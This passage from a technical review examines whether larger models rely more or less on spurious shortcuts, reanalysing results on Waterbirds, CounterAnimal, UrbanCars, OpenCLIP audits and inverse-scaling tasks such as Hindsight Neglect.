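| R101x1 | 90.2% | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| R50x3 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 89.8% |

With ImageNet-1k pretraining, increasing model size lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.6 points in the 2022 figures but raised it by 5.2 points in the 2023 figures. The average accuracies are the same in both versions, so the later figures may correct an error. If the later figures are right, the two smaller BiT networks gained nearly 5 points from the larger dataset, more than the 2.9 points the smallest DeiT-III gained.

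Ghosal and Li also varied the amount of fine-tuning data, which is a cleaner test of the effect of data quantity. They kept ImageNet-21k pretraining throughout and cut Waterbirds to a quarter and then a tenth of its size, keeping the mix of groups almost the same. The number of waterbirds on land fell from 56 to 13 to 5.

| Network | 4,795 pictures | 1,199 pictures | 480 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
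| DeiT-III small | 76.2% | 63.7% | 54.9% |
| DeiT-III base | 82.5% | 71.7% | 60.6% |
| Gain from size | +6.3 | +8.0 | +5.7 |
| BiT R50x1 | 75.1% | 63.1% | 49.3% |
| BiT R50x3 | 80.5% | 62.1% | 52.2% |
| Gain from size | +5.4 | −1.0 | +2.9 |

For DeiT-III, the effects of model size and training data were nearly additive. Cutting the data to a tenth lowered scores by about 21 points at either size, and the larger network stayed 6 to 8 points ahead. A size sweep on any one of these datasets would have roughly predicted the effect of size on the others. For BiT, the benefit of size was smaller and less regular when data were scarce.

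### CounterAnimal

CLIP models allow a larger grid because several groups have trained the same network designs on different web collections. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested such models on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs from the nature site iNaturalist. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand with 14 categories, such as snow, grass and sky.

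*Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* built its test by running one CLIP model zero-shot on animal photographs, with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the possible answers. It compared the model's accuracy on each animal across backgrounds and kept the animal if accuracy varied by more than 5%. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed what the project page calls the "common" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "counter" group. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. The finished test covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photographs.

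The model that sorted the photographs was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. ("B" means the base size, and "32" is the width in pixels of each square patch.) Wang and colleagues checked whether other CLIP models had the same weakness, first by changing the network and then by changing the data.

| What varied | Model | Common | Counter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both panels | ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
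| Network | ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Network | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| Data | ViT-B/32, OpenAI's 400 million pictures | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| Data | ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |

Both panels start from the model that sorted the photographs. Its drop is probably exaggerated because its own mistakes determined the counter group. The biggest improvement from changing the network, between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, has little to do with parameter count. The two have nearly the same number of weights, but ViT-B/16 cuts each picture into four times as many patches, so it processes finer detail and uses more compute.

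Wang and colleagues therefore left out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they examined scale. Their published scores cover every combination of two networks and five collections, shown here with LAION-400M for comparison. ViT-L/14 has about 3.5 times as many weights in its image network as ViT-B/16 and uses slightly smaller patches.

| Training pictures | ViT-B/16, counter | ViT-L/14, counter | Gain from larger network | ViT-B/16, drop | ViT-L/14, drop |
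|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 52.2% | 63.3% | +11.1 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION-2B | 53.2% | 66.3% | +13.1 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | 56.6% | 70.3% | +13.7 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 64.2% | 79.9% | +15.7 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 70.6% | 80.6% | +9.9 | 14.4 | 10.2 |

For each training set, ViT-L/14 recognised more of the counter photographs than the smaller ViT-B/16. Increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pictures raised accuracy on these photographs by only 1 point for ViT-B/16 and 3 for ViT-L/14. Replacing LAION-2B with DFN-2B, a strictly filtered collection of about the same size, raised it by 17 points for ViT-B/16 and 14 for ViT-L/14. ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B did better on the counter photographs than ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, and about as well as ViT-L/14 trained on OpenAI's pictures.

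Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust to spurious features, including when measured by effective robustness. The grid more strongly supports a general gain in accuracy. The log-odds gap in accuracy between common and counter photographs hardly changed from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 for models trained on either LAION collection or DFN-2B. It narrowed from 0.82 to 0.74 with DataComp-1B and widened from 0.73 to 0.90 with OpenAI's data.

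As on UrbanCars, a model can show a small drop in percentage points because its accuracy is low overall. A ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-image subset of DataComp recognised only 25.9% of common and 11.7% of counter photographs, a drop of 14.3 points. The same architecture trained on the full collection dropped 22.2 points. The gaps are almost equal in log-odds, at 0.98 and 1.00.

### Why ImageNet models did better

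Networks trained with ImageNet's labels lost less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, which reverses the usual ranking. The likely reason is adversarial filtering, since a CLIP model sorted the photographs. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead. The table compares the accuracy drops on the two tests.

| Network | Training | Drop, sorted by CLIP | Drop, sorted by ImageNet model |
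|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP (OpenAI) | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP (OpenAI) | 16.5 | 17.1 |

The ranking reversed for the ResNet-50, partly because the test was selected using the ImageNet version's own mistakes. For ViT-B/16, the ImageNet network's advantage disappeared, leaving the two drops nearly equal. The backgrounds also changed, with the counter background for ostriches going from water on the first test to rock on the second. Neither test measures reliance on backgrounds in general, so the size effect on one may not carry over to the other.

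Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, question whether backgrounds explain most of the CounterAnimal gap. They used a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture, to cut out the animal and place it on a plain grey background. A ViT-L/14 CLIP model still did better on the common photographs, though the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They also tested a version of CLIP that can take the outline as an extra input while the background stays visible. Its gap was 17.0 points without the outline and 15.2 with it.

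Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the counter photographs are harder for reasons beyond their backgrounds. A weakness of the method is that it needs the correct answer, because it picks the cut-out that the model is most likely to label correctly. But picking cut-outs without the answer left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. Birds on different backgrounds can also differ in pose. The common flamingos are on water and the counter flamingos are in the sky, so many of the counter birds are probably flying and would still be in that pose on a grey background.

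A larger network may do better on counter photographs simply by recognising awkward poses, which would affect the size comparison. Cutting the animals out of their backgrounds for every cell of the grid would show how much of the larger network's gain remains.

### Separating new pictures from repeated ones

*Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning* (Cherti et al., 2023) had already reported a more systematic grid of CLIP models. The grid varies model size (five sizes of vision transformer), training data (LAION datasets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs) and training length (3, 13 and 34 billion images processed). Varying training length separates the effect of fresh data from that of longer training. At 34 billion images, a model makes about 425 passes over the smallest dataset and fewer than 20 over the largest.

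The two largest networks, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, have only one run each. Both trained on LAION-2B, ViT-H/14 for 34 billion images and ViT-g/14 for 13 billion. Neither trained on a smaller dataset, so the grid can't show whether their size would help or hurt with less data. Comparing the two also mixes the effects of size and training length. The study measured accuracy and how well models match images to captions, so its results don't directly concern shortcuts.

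Training length can affect results on a shortcut test, as Wang and colleagues found with two versions of a ViT-G/14 trained on LAION-2B. According to the labels on the published models, one processed 12 billion pictures and the other 34 billion. The longer run raised counter accuracy from 68.5% to 73.3% and cut the drop from 15.3 points to 13.5. The accuracy gain is larger than either network in the previous grid got from five times as many LAION pictures.

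### The same design applied to social bias

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, used the same kind of grid to study social bias in CLIP models. They tested whether the models matched portraits of some groups of people more often than others to harmful captions, which were about crime or about animals and other non-human things. This outcome is related to shortcut reliance but differs from it because the test has no correct answer.

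They measured skew, the relative difference between two groups' rates. If a model matches 12% of one group and 8% of another to crime captions, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. The planned grid has eight cells, crossing two networks, two dataset sizes and two data sources. OpenAI's models come only in the 400-million-pair version, so the results cover six cells. The table gives the gender skew for the crime test on FairFace, a set of face portraits, and PATA, a set of photographs of people in everyday scenes.

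| Training data | FairFace, ViT-B/32 | FairFace, ViT-L/14 | PATA, ViT-B/32 | PATA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 1.19 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| LAION-400M | 0.45 | 2.18 | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| LAION-2B | 1.07 | 2.65 | 1.98 | 1.24 |

On FairFace, the larger network had less gender skew with OpenAI's data and more with either LAION dataset. Averaging over data sources would hide this reversal. But on PATA, the larger network had less skew with LAION-2B, and racial skew on FairFace rose with network size for all three datasets. Six models with such mixed results are too little evidence for Al Sahili and colleagues' claim that data source is the primary driver of bias.

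Skew also becomes unstable when few people get the harmful label. On FairFace with LAION-400M, the larger network matched 3% of portraits to crime captions and the smaller one 6%, so a small difference between groups affects the larger network's skew more. The larger network, ViT-L/14, received larger images and split them into smaller patches, 576 per image against 49 for ViT-B/32, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

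### Paying for a grid

Running a full grid of model sizes and dataset sizes can take only a little more compute than scaling the two together. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the grid's total is roughly the sum of the model sizes times the sum of the dataset sizes. With model sizes of 1 and 10 units and datasets of 1 and 10 units, the four runs take 1, 10, 10 and 100 units of compute, or 121 in all. A developer who scales size and data together already does the runs that take 1 and 100 units, so the other two add about 20%.

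With three sizes and three datasets, each four times the last, the full grid costs 21 × 21 = 441 units and the scaled family alone costs 273. The largest cell accounts for 256 of the 441 units, so leaving it out saves more than half the money. But the study then has no results for the largest models trained on the largest dataset, which are often the ones people want to use.

Repeated runs add to the compute needed. If each cell's score has a standard error of σ, a main effect in a two-by-two grid has a standard error of σ and the interaction has one of 2σ. If σ is 2 points, an interaction must be about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. An interaction of 2 points, like those for DeiT-III and Swin, is therefore hard to tell from noise even when each score averages three runs.

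Suppose a researcher already has a small model trained on a small dataset and a large model trained on a large dataset, and has money to train only one more. If the question is whether to pay for a larger model, the researcher should train the small model on the large dataset, because comparing it with the existing large model gives the effect of size on the data the developer would actually use. If the concern is memorised exceptions, the researcher should train the large model on the small dataset, where weights per example are highest. The two runs cost the same, and with both the researcher can estimate the interaction between model size and training data.

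After the corners, a cell in the middle is the most useful addition, because the corners alone can't show a peak or dip between them. The BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k did best on Waterbirds at the middle size, so testing only the smallest and largest would have missed that peak. A published collection, such as the 194 models that Sarridis and colleagues audited, may already contain some of these cells if the other training settings match.

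Researchers rarely make data diversity an axis, partly because it has no single scale and partly because it takes a lot of compute. Training on a smaller dataset or with a smaller network takes less compute, but training on a less varied dataset takes as much as training on a varied one of the same size. Adding three levels of diversity to a grid therefore triples its compute, including that of the largest cell. Researchers usually vary the data source instead, as in the comparison of LAION-2B with DFN-2B, but this changes caption quality, subjects and the mix of backgrounds at the same time.

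Varying the diversity of fine-tuning data takes less compute than varying that of pretraining data. Because the Waterbirds pictures are composites, a researcher can change the share of waterbirds on land while keeping the number of pictures at 4,795. Crossing three network sizes with three shares, such as 5%, 20% and 50%, would take only nine fine-tuning runs per random seed. Sreekumar and Boddeti crossed size with the share of exceptions, but only for tiny networks on artificial data points.

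## Comparing models that others have already trained

Few research groups can afford to train a grid of large models, but anyone can download trained ones. OpenCLIP, a public code library, distributes the weights of many published image-text models. A researcher can run them all on a shortcut test and see how scores vary with parameter count and training data. Sarridis and colleagues did this for their 194 models on a single graphics card. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and belong to 16 families, each with its own design or training method. They were trained on 24 datasets, each with between 13 million and 12.8 billion captioned pictures.

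Comparing existing models is cheap because their developers have already paid for the training. But the developers weren't trying to isolate the effect of size, and they often change several other things when they build a larger model.

### Correlations across 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by each property and by each score, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

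$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Pairs in the training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that extra parameters help less as the shortcuts become more complex, since CelebA has one shortcut and UrbanCars has two. But the two tests also differ in their images, which are photographs of faces in CelebA and composite pictures of cars in UrbanCars, so two tests are not enough to show that the number of shortcuts is responsible.

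A rank correlation also measures how consistently two things rise together, not how much. It would be 1 if every increase in parameters added a tenth of a point, but far lower if a tenfold increase added ten points on average and models of the same size differed by thirty. On UrbanCars, models do differ that much. Two networks with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4%.

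Zero-shot testing may add to this scatter because no training step balances the city-car captions against the country-car ones. If a network places "pickup" slightly too close to every picture of a car, it will label too many city cars as country cars, and its worst-group accuracy will be low even if the background and the second object don't affect its predictions.

The choice of captions changes the result. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the shortcut tests with the 80 caption templates normally used for ImageNet, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. For 194 independent models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.07, so only the higher value is distinguishable from zero. The correlation between dataset size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The correlation between dataset size and ImageNet accuracy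 also changed, from 0.59 to 0.53, although the ImageNet captions should have been the same both times, so something besides the captions may have differed between the two analyses.

Sarridis and colleagues also split the UrbanCars pictures by which shortcuts conflict with the car.

| Pictures | Correlation with parameter count | Correlation with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match | 0.52 | 0.53 |
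| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

One suggestion is that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context matches the car but not when it conflicts. The pattern fits that idea, but all four correlations with parameter count are positive. Larger models tended to do slightly better even on the hardest pictures, so these figures don't show that extra parameters made performance worse.

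### Very weak models and the effect of dataset size

Some of the models were trained on so little data that they perform very poorly. The networks trained on CommonPool-13M, a web collection of 13 million pairs, average 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on 128 million pairs from the same source average 23.8% and 40.7%. Including such models could produce a correlation between dataset size and worst-group accuracy even if extra data made no difference beyond a few hundred million pairs.

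Sarridis and colleagues list 19 datasets with at least three models each, which allows a rough check. Across these datasets, the rank correlation between dataset size and average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars is 0.63. Without the three smallest datasets it drops to 0.38, below the value of about 0.5 needed for significance at the 5% level with 16 datasets. So the weakest models account for much of the relationship, and what remains could be chance. This check weights every dataset equally, so the result for individual models could differ. The CommonPool networks trained on 13 and 128 million pairs all use the small ViT-B/32 design, so leaving them out would probably lower the correlation with parameter count too.

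The evidence for filtering is also weaker than it looks. Sarridis and colleagues credit filtering with the 25-point gap between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they call unfiltered. But the OpenCLIP weights trained on 2.5 billion CommonCrawl pairs are named after MetaCLIP, a project whose data Sarridis and colleagues describe as curated. If they tested those weights, they compared two curated datasets. In their other results, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on CommonPool-1B both average 62.0%, though the DataComp models score 23 points higher on ImageNet. The CounterAnimal grid is better evidence for filtering because it compares the same network trained on different collections.

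### Eleven matched groups

To get closer to a controlled comparison, Sarridis and colleagues looked for matched groups, sets of published models that differ in only one recorded property. They found 11 groups in which the vision transformers differ in size but share the same family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size. Moving to a larger model in the same group raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.63 points on average, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars.

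| Family and training data | Picture width in pixels | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy, smallest to largest model | Change from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | 48.0, 26.8, 55.6 | +7.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 | +5.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | 58.4, 78.4, 58.4 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 256 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 | −32.0 |
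| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 384 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 | −4.8 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 512 | 77.6, 52.0 | −25.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 256 | 61.6, 36.8 | −24.8 |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 384 | 67.2, 56.8 | −10.4 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | 46.1, 52.0 | +5.9 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | 76.8, 31.2 | −45.6 |

The average of −4.22 comes from 26 comparisons, which are all the possible pairs within the 11 groups. These pairs overlap. In a group with scores $a$, $b$ and $c$, the three differences add up to

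$$(b-a) + (c-a) + (c-b) = 2(c-a),$$

so the middle model cancels out and the change from smallest to largest counts twice. In the LAION-2B group it counts three times, and the step between the two middle models, a gain of 21.2 points, counts once more. That group alone adds 38 points to the total.

Comparing the smallest and largest models in each group, so that each group counts once, gives four rises, six falls and one tie, with an average change of −10.8 points. The published average therefore understates the fall. Neither average is precise, because the standard error is about 4.8 points for the 26 pairs, even if they were independent, and about 5.5 for the 11 groups.

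The 11 groups aren't independent either. SigLIP2's base network has a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on CelebA at all three resolutions, and the large network has 85.5%, 85.5% and 85.6%. CLIPA's scores are almost as close. Developers often train a network once and then briefly continue training it at a higher resolution, so the versions of each network at different resolutions are probably near-copies of one model. Averaging the groups that share a family and training data leaves six, of which three rise and three fall. The average change is −7.0 points, with a standard error of 5.6.

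All the evidence of harm comes from SigLIP, SigLIP2 and one MetaCLIP2 group. The nine comparisons among SigLIP and SigLIP2 models average −14.9 points, and the other 17 average +1.5. In all five SigLIP and SigLIP2 groups, the large network did worse than the base one, by 10 to 48 points. The limited number of test pictures can't explain these gaps, since each score has a standard error of roughly 3 points. They may reflect an effect of size specific to this training method or dataset, or a single large network in each family that did badly by chance. In SigLIP2, the still larger "gopt" network recovered 16 points at one resolution and 35 at another.

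The MetaCLIP2 results are harder to believe, because the same increase in size adds 5.9 points at 224 pixels but subtracts 45.6 at 378. The smaller network's 46.1% is the only score in the table that isn't a multiple of 0.4 points, so it is probably an average of several published versions. Its ImageNet accuracy is also nine points lower at 224 pixels than at 378. One possible cause is a loading error. Some weights need a particular activation function (the function a network applies to each unit's total input), and according to OpenCLIP's instructions, loading them under the plain model name lowers accuracy. A survey that tests every name in the library could include such mismatches.

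### How well the LAION-2B group matches

The LAION-2B group has four model sizes, more than any other group, and its developers described how they trained the models. *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) covers the three smaller models, and *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) covers the largest. Batch size, the number of picture-caption pairs the network processes before each update, matters more than usual in this kind of training because the network has to match each picture to its own caption among all the captions in the batch.

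| Network | Parameters | Pictures processed | Batch size | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | 428 million | 32 billion | 79,000, then 86,000 | 72.8% |
| H/14 | 986 million | 32 billion | 79,000 | 48.8% |
| g/14, two versions | 1.37 billion | 12 billion; 34 billion | 32,000, then 64,000; about 88,000 | 70.0% |
| bigG/14 | 2.54 billion | about 39 billion | 160,000 | 78.4% |

So the matched group varied in both training length and batch size. The single g/14 score probably combines two networks, one of which processed almost three times as many images during training as the other. Beaumont gives 76.6% on ImageNet for the shorter run, and a reply in a Hugging Face thread opened by AlexWortega gives 78.5% for the longer one. Sarridis and colleagues report 77.5%, about halfway between the two.

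The bigG/14 network differs the most. For most of its training, the developers hid half of each picture's patches to save compute, and they doubled the learning rate. They then fine-tuned it three times on whole pictures, once on a subset of LAION-2B chosen for its attractive images, and averaged the weights of the results. Fine-tuning and averaging raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.07% to 80.1%. Its lead on UrbanCars could come from any of these steps or from its size.

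Training length can't explain the biggest drop, in which H/14 did 24 points worse than L/14, because both models processed the same number of pictures with similar batch sizes. Their training histories still differ in smaller ways. LAION, the organisation that released the data and the models, reports that L/14's loss spiked partway through training and the run failed. Beaumont's team fixed the problem by changing the number format, and used the same fix to finish H/14. H/14's text network, which converts captions into numbers, is also almost three times as large. With one run of each size, we can't tell whether H/14 did badly because of its size or because of chance in training.

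Other matched groups separate parameters from compute. Sarridis and colleagues found seven pairs of networks with the same dataset and transformer size but different patch widths, 16 or 32 pixels, like ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 in the CounterAnimal comparison. The networks with 16-pixel patches did 6.8 points better on UrbanCars on average and won six of the seven comparisons. The exception, the DataComp-1B pair, is probably poorly matched, since one of OpenCLIP's DataComp networks with 16-pixel patches processed only about 1 billion images, against 13 billion or more for those with 32-pixel patches. Without that pair, the average advantage is 9.5 points. This suggests that finer detail, or the extra compute that goes with it, helps more reliably than extra parameters, at least when a shortcut sits next to a small object.

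### Effects within and across families

*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) examines whether language models rely less on shortcuts if they learn to write an explanation after each answer. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes each of BART, GPT-2 and T5, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on sentence-pair and common-sense questions. They then measured how much the explanations changed accuracy on HANS and other tests in which shortcuts fail. They found an effect of model size only within model families.

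Ross and colleagues found that the larger model in each family generally benefited more from the explanations, or lost less. For example, explanations made the base version of BART less robust when there was a lot of training data, but not the large version. When they compared all six models without regard to family, size had no noticeable effect. They measured the benefit of a training method, not shortcut reliance itself, and had only two sizes per family. But comparing models across families can hide an effect of size on any score.

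Here is an invented example in which doubling a model's size always adds five points.

| Family | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million parameters, 70% | 200 million, 75% |
| B | 200 million parameters, 68% | 400 million, 73% |
| C | 400 million parameters, 66% | 800 million, 71% |

A straight line through all six models falls by 0.1 points per doubling, so size appears to have no effect. Family C has the largest models but the worst training data, and the two effects cancel. If family C had the best data, the line would exaggerate the effect of size. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the families differ in their pretraining tasks. BART was trained to repair damaged text, GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word, and the versions of T5 in the study were trained to do both. Ross and colleagues suggest that this could be why T5 behaved differently.

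The families of image-text models also differ in their data, and audits of published models usually find that data matter more than design. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models, covering 26 datasets and 55 architectures, for social bias. Their 26 association tests check, for example, whether a model places one group of people closer to pleasant words than another. The pretraining dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and architecture had very little effect. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang and colleagues found that different models tended to have large spurious gaps on the same ImageNet classes, and concluded that what a model trains on matters far more than how it trains.

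A dataset's name can stand for more than its pictures. With 131 models and 26 datasets, there are about five models per dataset, and models that share a dataset often share a developer, batch size and training schedule. If a statistical model includes the dataset's name, its estimate of the data effect will include the effects of all of these. The direction of the data effect also depends on the measure. Ghate and colleagues found more social bias in models trained on datasets with sophisticated filters, whereas Sarridis and colleagues found higher worst-group accuracy in models trained on filtered data. These results are compatible because worst-group accuracy measures how often a model is correct, and an association test has no correct answer.

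### Statistical adjustments

Partial correlation is the usual way to remove the effect of a recorded property. It estimates how closely size and score are related among models with the same amount of data:

$$r_{NS \cdot D} = \frac{r_{NS} - r_{ND}\,r_{DS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ND}^2)(1 - r_{DS}^2)}}.$$

Here $r_{NS}$ is the correlation between parameter count and score, $r_{DS}$ between dataset size and score, and $r_{ND}$ between parameter count and dataset size. Sarridis and colleagues don't report $r_{ND}$, so the table shows results for UrbanCars at three assumed values of $r_{ND}$.

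| Correlation between parameter count and dataset size | Partial correlation with size, car-type captions | Partial correlation with size, ImageNet templates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

The sign of the partial correlation depends on the choice of captions and on $r_{ND}$, the correlation between model size and dataset size, which the study doesn't report. Calculating $r_{ND}$ would be easy with the original data, but the result would still be adjusted only for dataset size. Dataset size here means the number of different pairs in the collection, so both versions of g/14 count as having the same data, although one processed almost three times as many images during training. Partial correlation can't correct for training length, batch size or filtering unless they were recorded, and it can't separate two properties that nearly always rise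 together.

Family effects don't need a complete record. The researcher gives each family its own baseline and fits one slope for size:

$$S_{ij} = a_i + b\log N_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the score of model $j$ in family $i$, $N_{ij}$ is its parameter count, $a_i$ is the family's baseline and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The baseline absorbs everything that models in a family share, including things nobody recorded. In the invented example, fitting this equation exactly recovers the gain of five points per doubling. Matched groups work the same way, since they compare each model only with others in its group.

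The method fails when something else changes with size inside a family, as the batch size and patch dropping did for bigG/14. Families with only one size add nothing to the estimate. If size helps in some families and hurts in others, as may be the case in the 11 groups, the single slope $b$ describes none of them well. A researcher can fit a separate slope for each family, but each slope is estimated from very few models. For example, the estimated gain for the LAION-2B group is about 9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of about 28.

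More published models would reduce that error only if they came from new families with several sizes each, or from repeated runs. Training a second copy of a small network with a different random initialization would take much less compute than training a larger network. If two such copies of L/14 could differ by 20 points on UrbanCars, most of the changes in the 11 groups could be due to initialization alone.

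## What well-known claims about scale can show

Four published results often serve as evidence about scale and shortcuts. Two suggest that larger language models follow misleading patterns in a prompt more readily. The third is that a 22-billion-parameter image network reportedly judges objects more by shape, as people do, than by surface texture. In the fourth, an image-text model trained on 400 million captioned pictures relied on backgrounds more than a different model trained on 12 million. The language-model results are fairly clean tests of size because most of the models compared were trained on the same amount of text, whereas the image comparisons changed several things at once.

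### Bets with misleading examples

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they scale up. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 tasks. One of these, Hindsight Neglect, is a shortcut test in which the shortcut is in the prompt instead of the training data.

Each prompt begins with ten example bets and asks whether the person in each made the right decision. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9% chance of earning 5 dollars. On average he would lose about 819 dollars, so the right answer is no, and he does lose. In all ten examples the good bets win and the bad ones lose, so a model can match every answer by looking at the outcome and ignoring the odds.

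In every final question, the outcome no longer matches the right answer. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and he happens to win. The right answer is still no, but a model that goes by the outcome will answer yes. A model that uses only the outcome therefore scores 0%, one that works out the odds scores 100%, and one that guesses scores 50%.

All the model series started near 50% accuracy and fell below it at about 10²² training operations, which corresponds to 4 to 6 billion parameters for a model that trains on 300 to 400 billion tokens. The small models probably scored near 50% because they could not use either the odds or the outcome, so their scores are not evidence that they resisted the shortcut.

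McKenzie and colleagues call a model larger if it took more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. To tell which, readers need to know how many tokens each model size processed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists these counts for five model series, and McKenzie and colleagues give estimates for GPT-2 and OPT.

| Series | Parameters | Tokens processed by each size |
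|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | about 28 billion |
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | 300 billion |
| OPT | 125 million to 175 billion | 180 billion |
| Anthropic's research models | 13 million to 52 billion | 400 billion |
| Gopher | 44 million to 280 billion | 300 billion (325 billion for the largest) |
| Chinchilla | 400 million, 1, 7 and 70 billion | 314, 314, 199 and 1,340 billion |
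| PaLM | 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion | 40 billion for the smallest, 780 billion for the rest |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | unpublished |

The OPT figure is doubtful, because Wei and colleagues credit the largest OPT model with the compute that 300 billion tokens would take.

In the first five series, every size processed the same or nearly the same number of tokens. Of the four questions about size, these series can answer the one about equal data and passes, and extra text can't explain why their larger models did worse. Equal token counts don't prove that all sizes in a series trained on identical text, as the Pythia models did. The Chinchilla series is harder to interpret because its 70-billion-parameter model also processed almost seven times as many tokens as its 7-billion-parameter model.

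McKenzie and colleagues tested each model size in the Anthropic series at 15 points during training, from about 30 million tokens to 400 billion, which gives a grid of model size and data quantity. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell during training at every size. Larger models and models trained for longer both relied more on the outcome. This makes it unlikely that parameter count alone caused the decline, although a model saved partway through training is not quite the same as one that completed a shorter run.

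### The trend reverses in PaLM

Wei and colleagues ran the prize tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. They also tried adding one worked example with its reasoning written out, which led the models to write out their own reasoning before answering.

| PaLM model | Tokens | Hindsight Neglect, original prompt | With written reasoning |
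|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 billion | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 780 billion | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 780 billion | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 780 billion | 88.3% | 97.1% |

Accuracy with the original prompt falls and then rises as models get larger, which Wei and colleagues call U-shaped scaling. They tentatively suggest that a small model can do neither the real task nor an easier "distractor task", a medium-sized model does the distractor task, and a large one can ignore it. Here the distractor task is reading off the outcome of the bet.

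The rising half of the U is much better evidence about the effect of size than the falling half. Between the 1-billion and 8-billion models, the number of tokens grew about twentyfold and compute about 150-fold, so the 27-point drop could come from the change in size, tokens or compute. The three larger models, which span the 68-point rise, all processed the same number of tokens.

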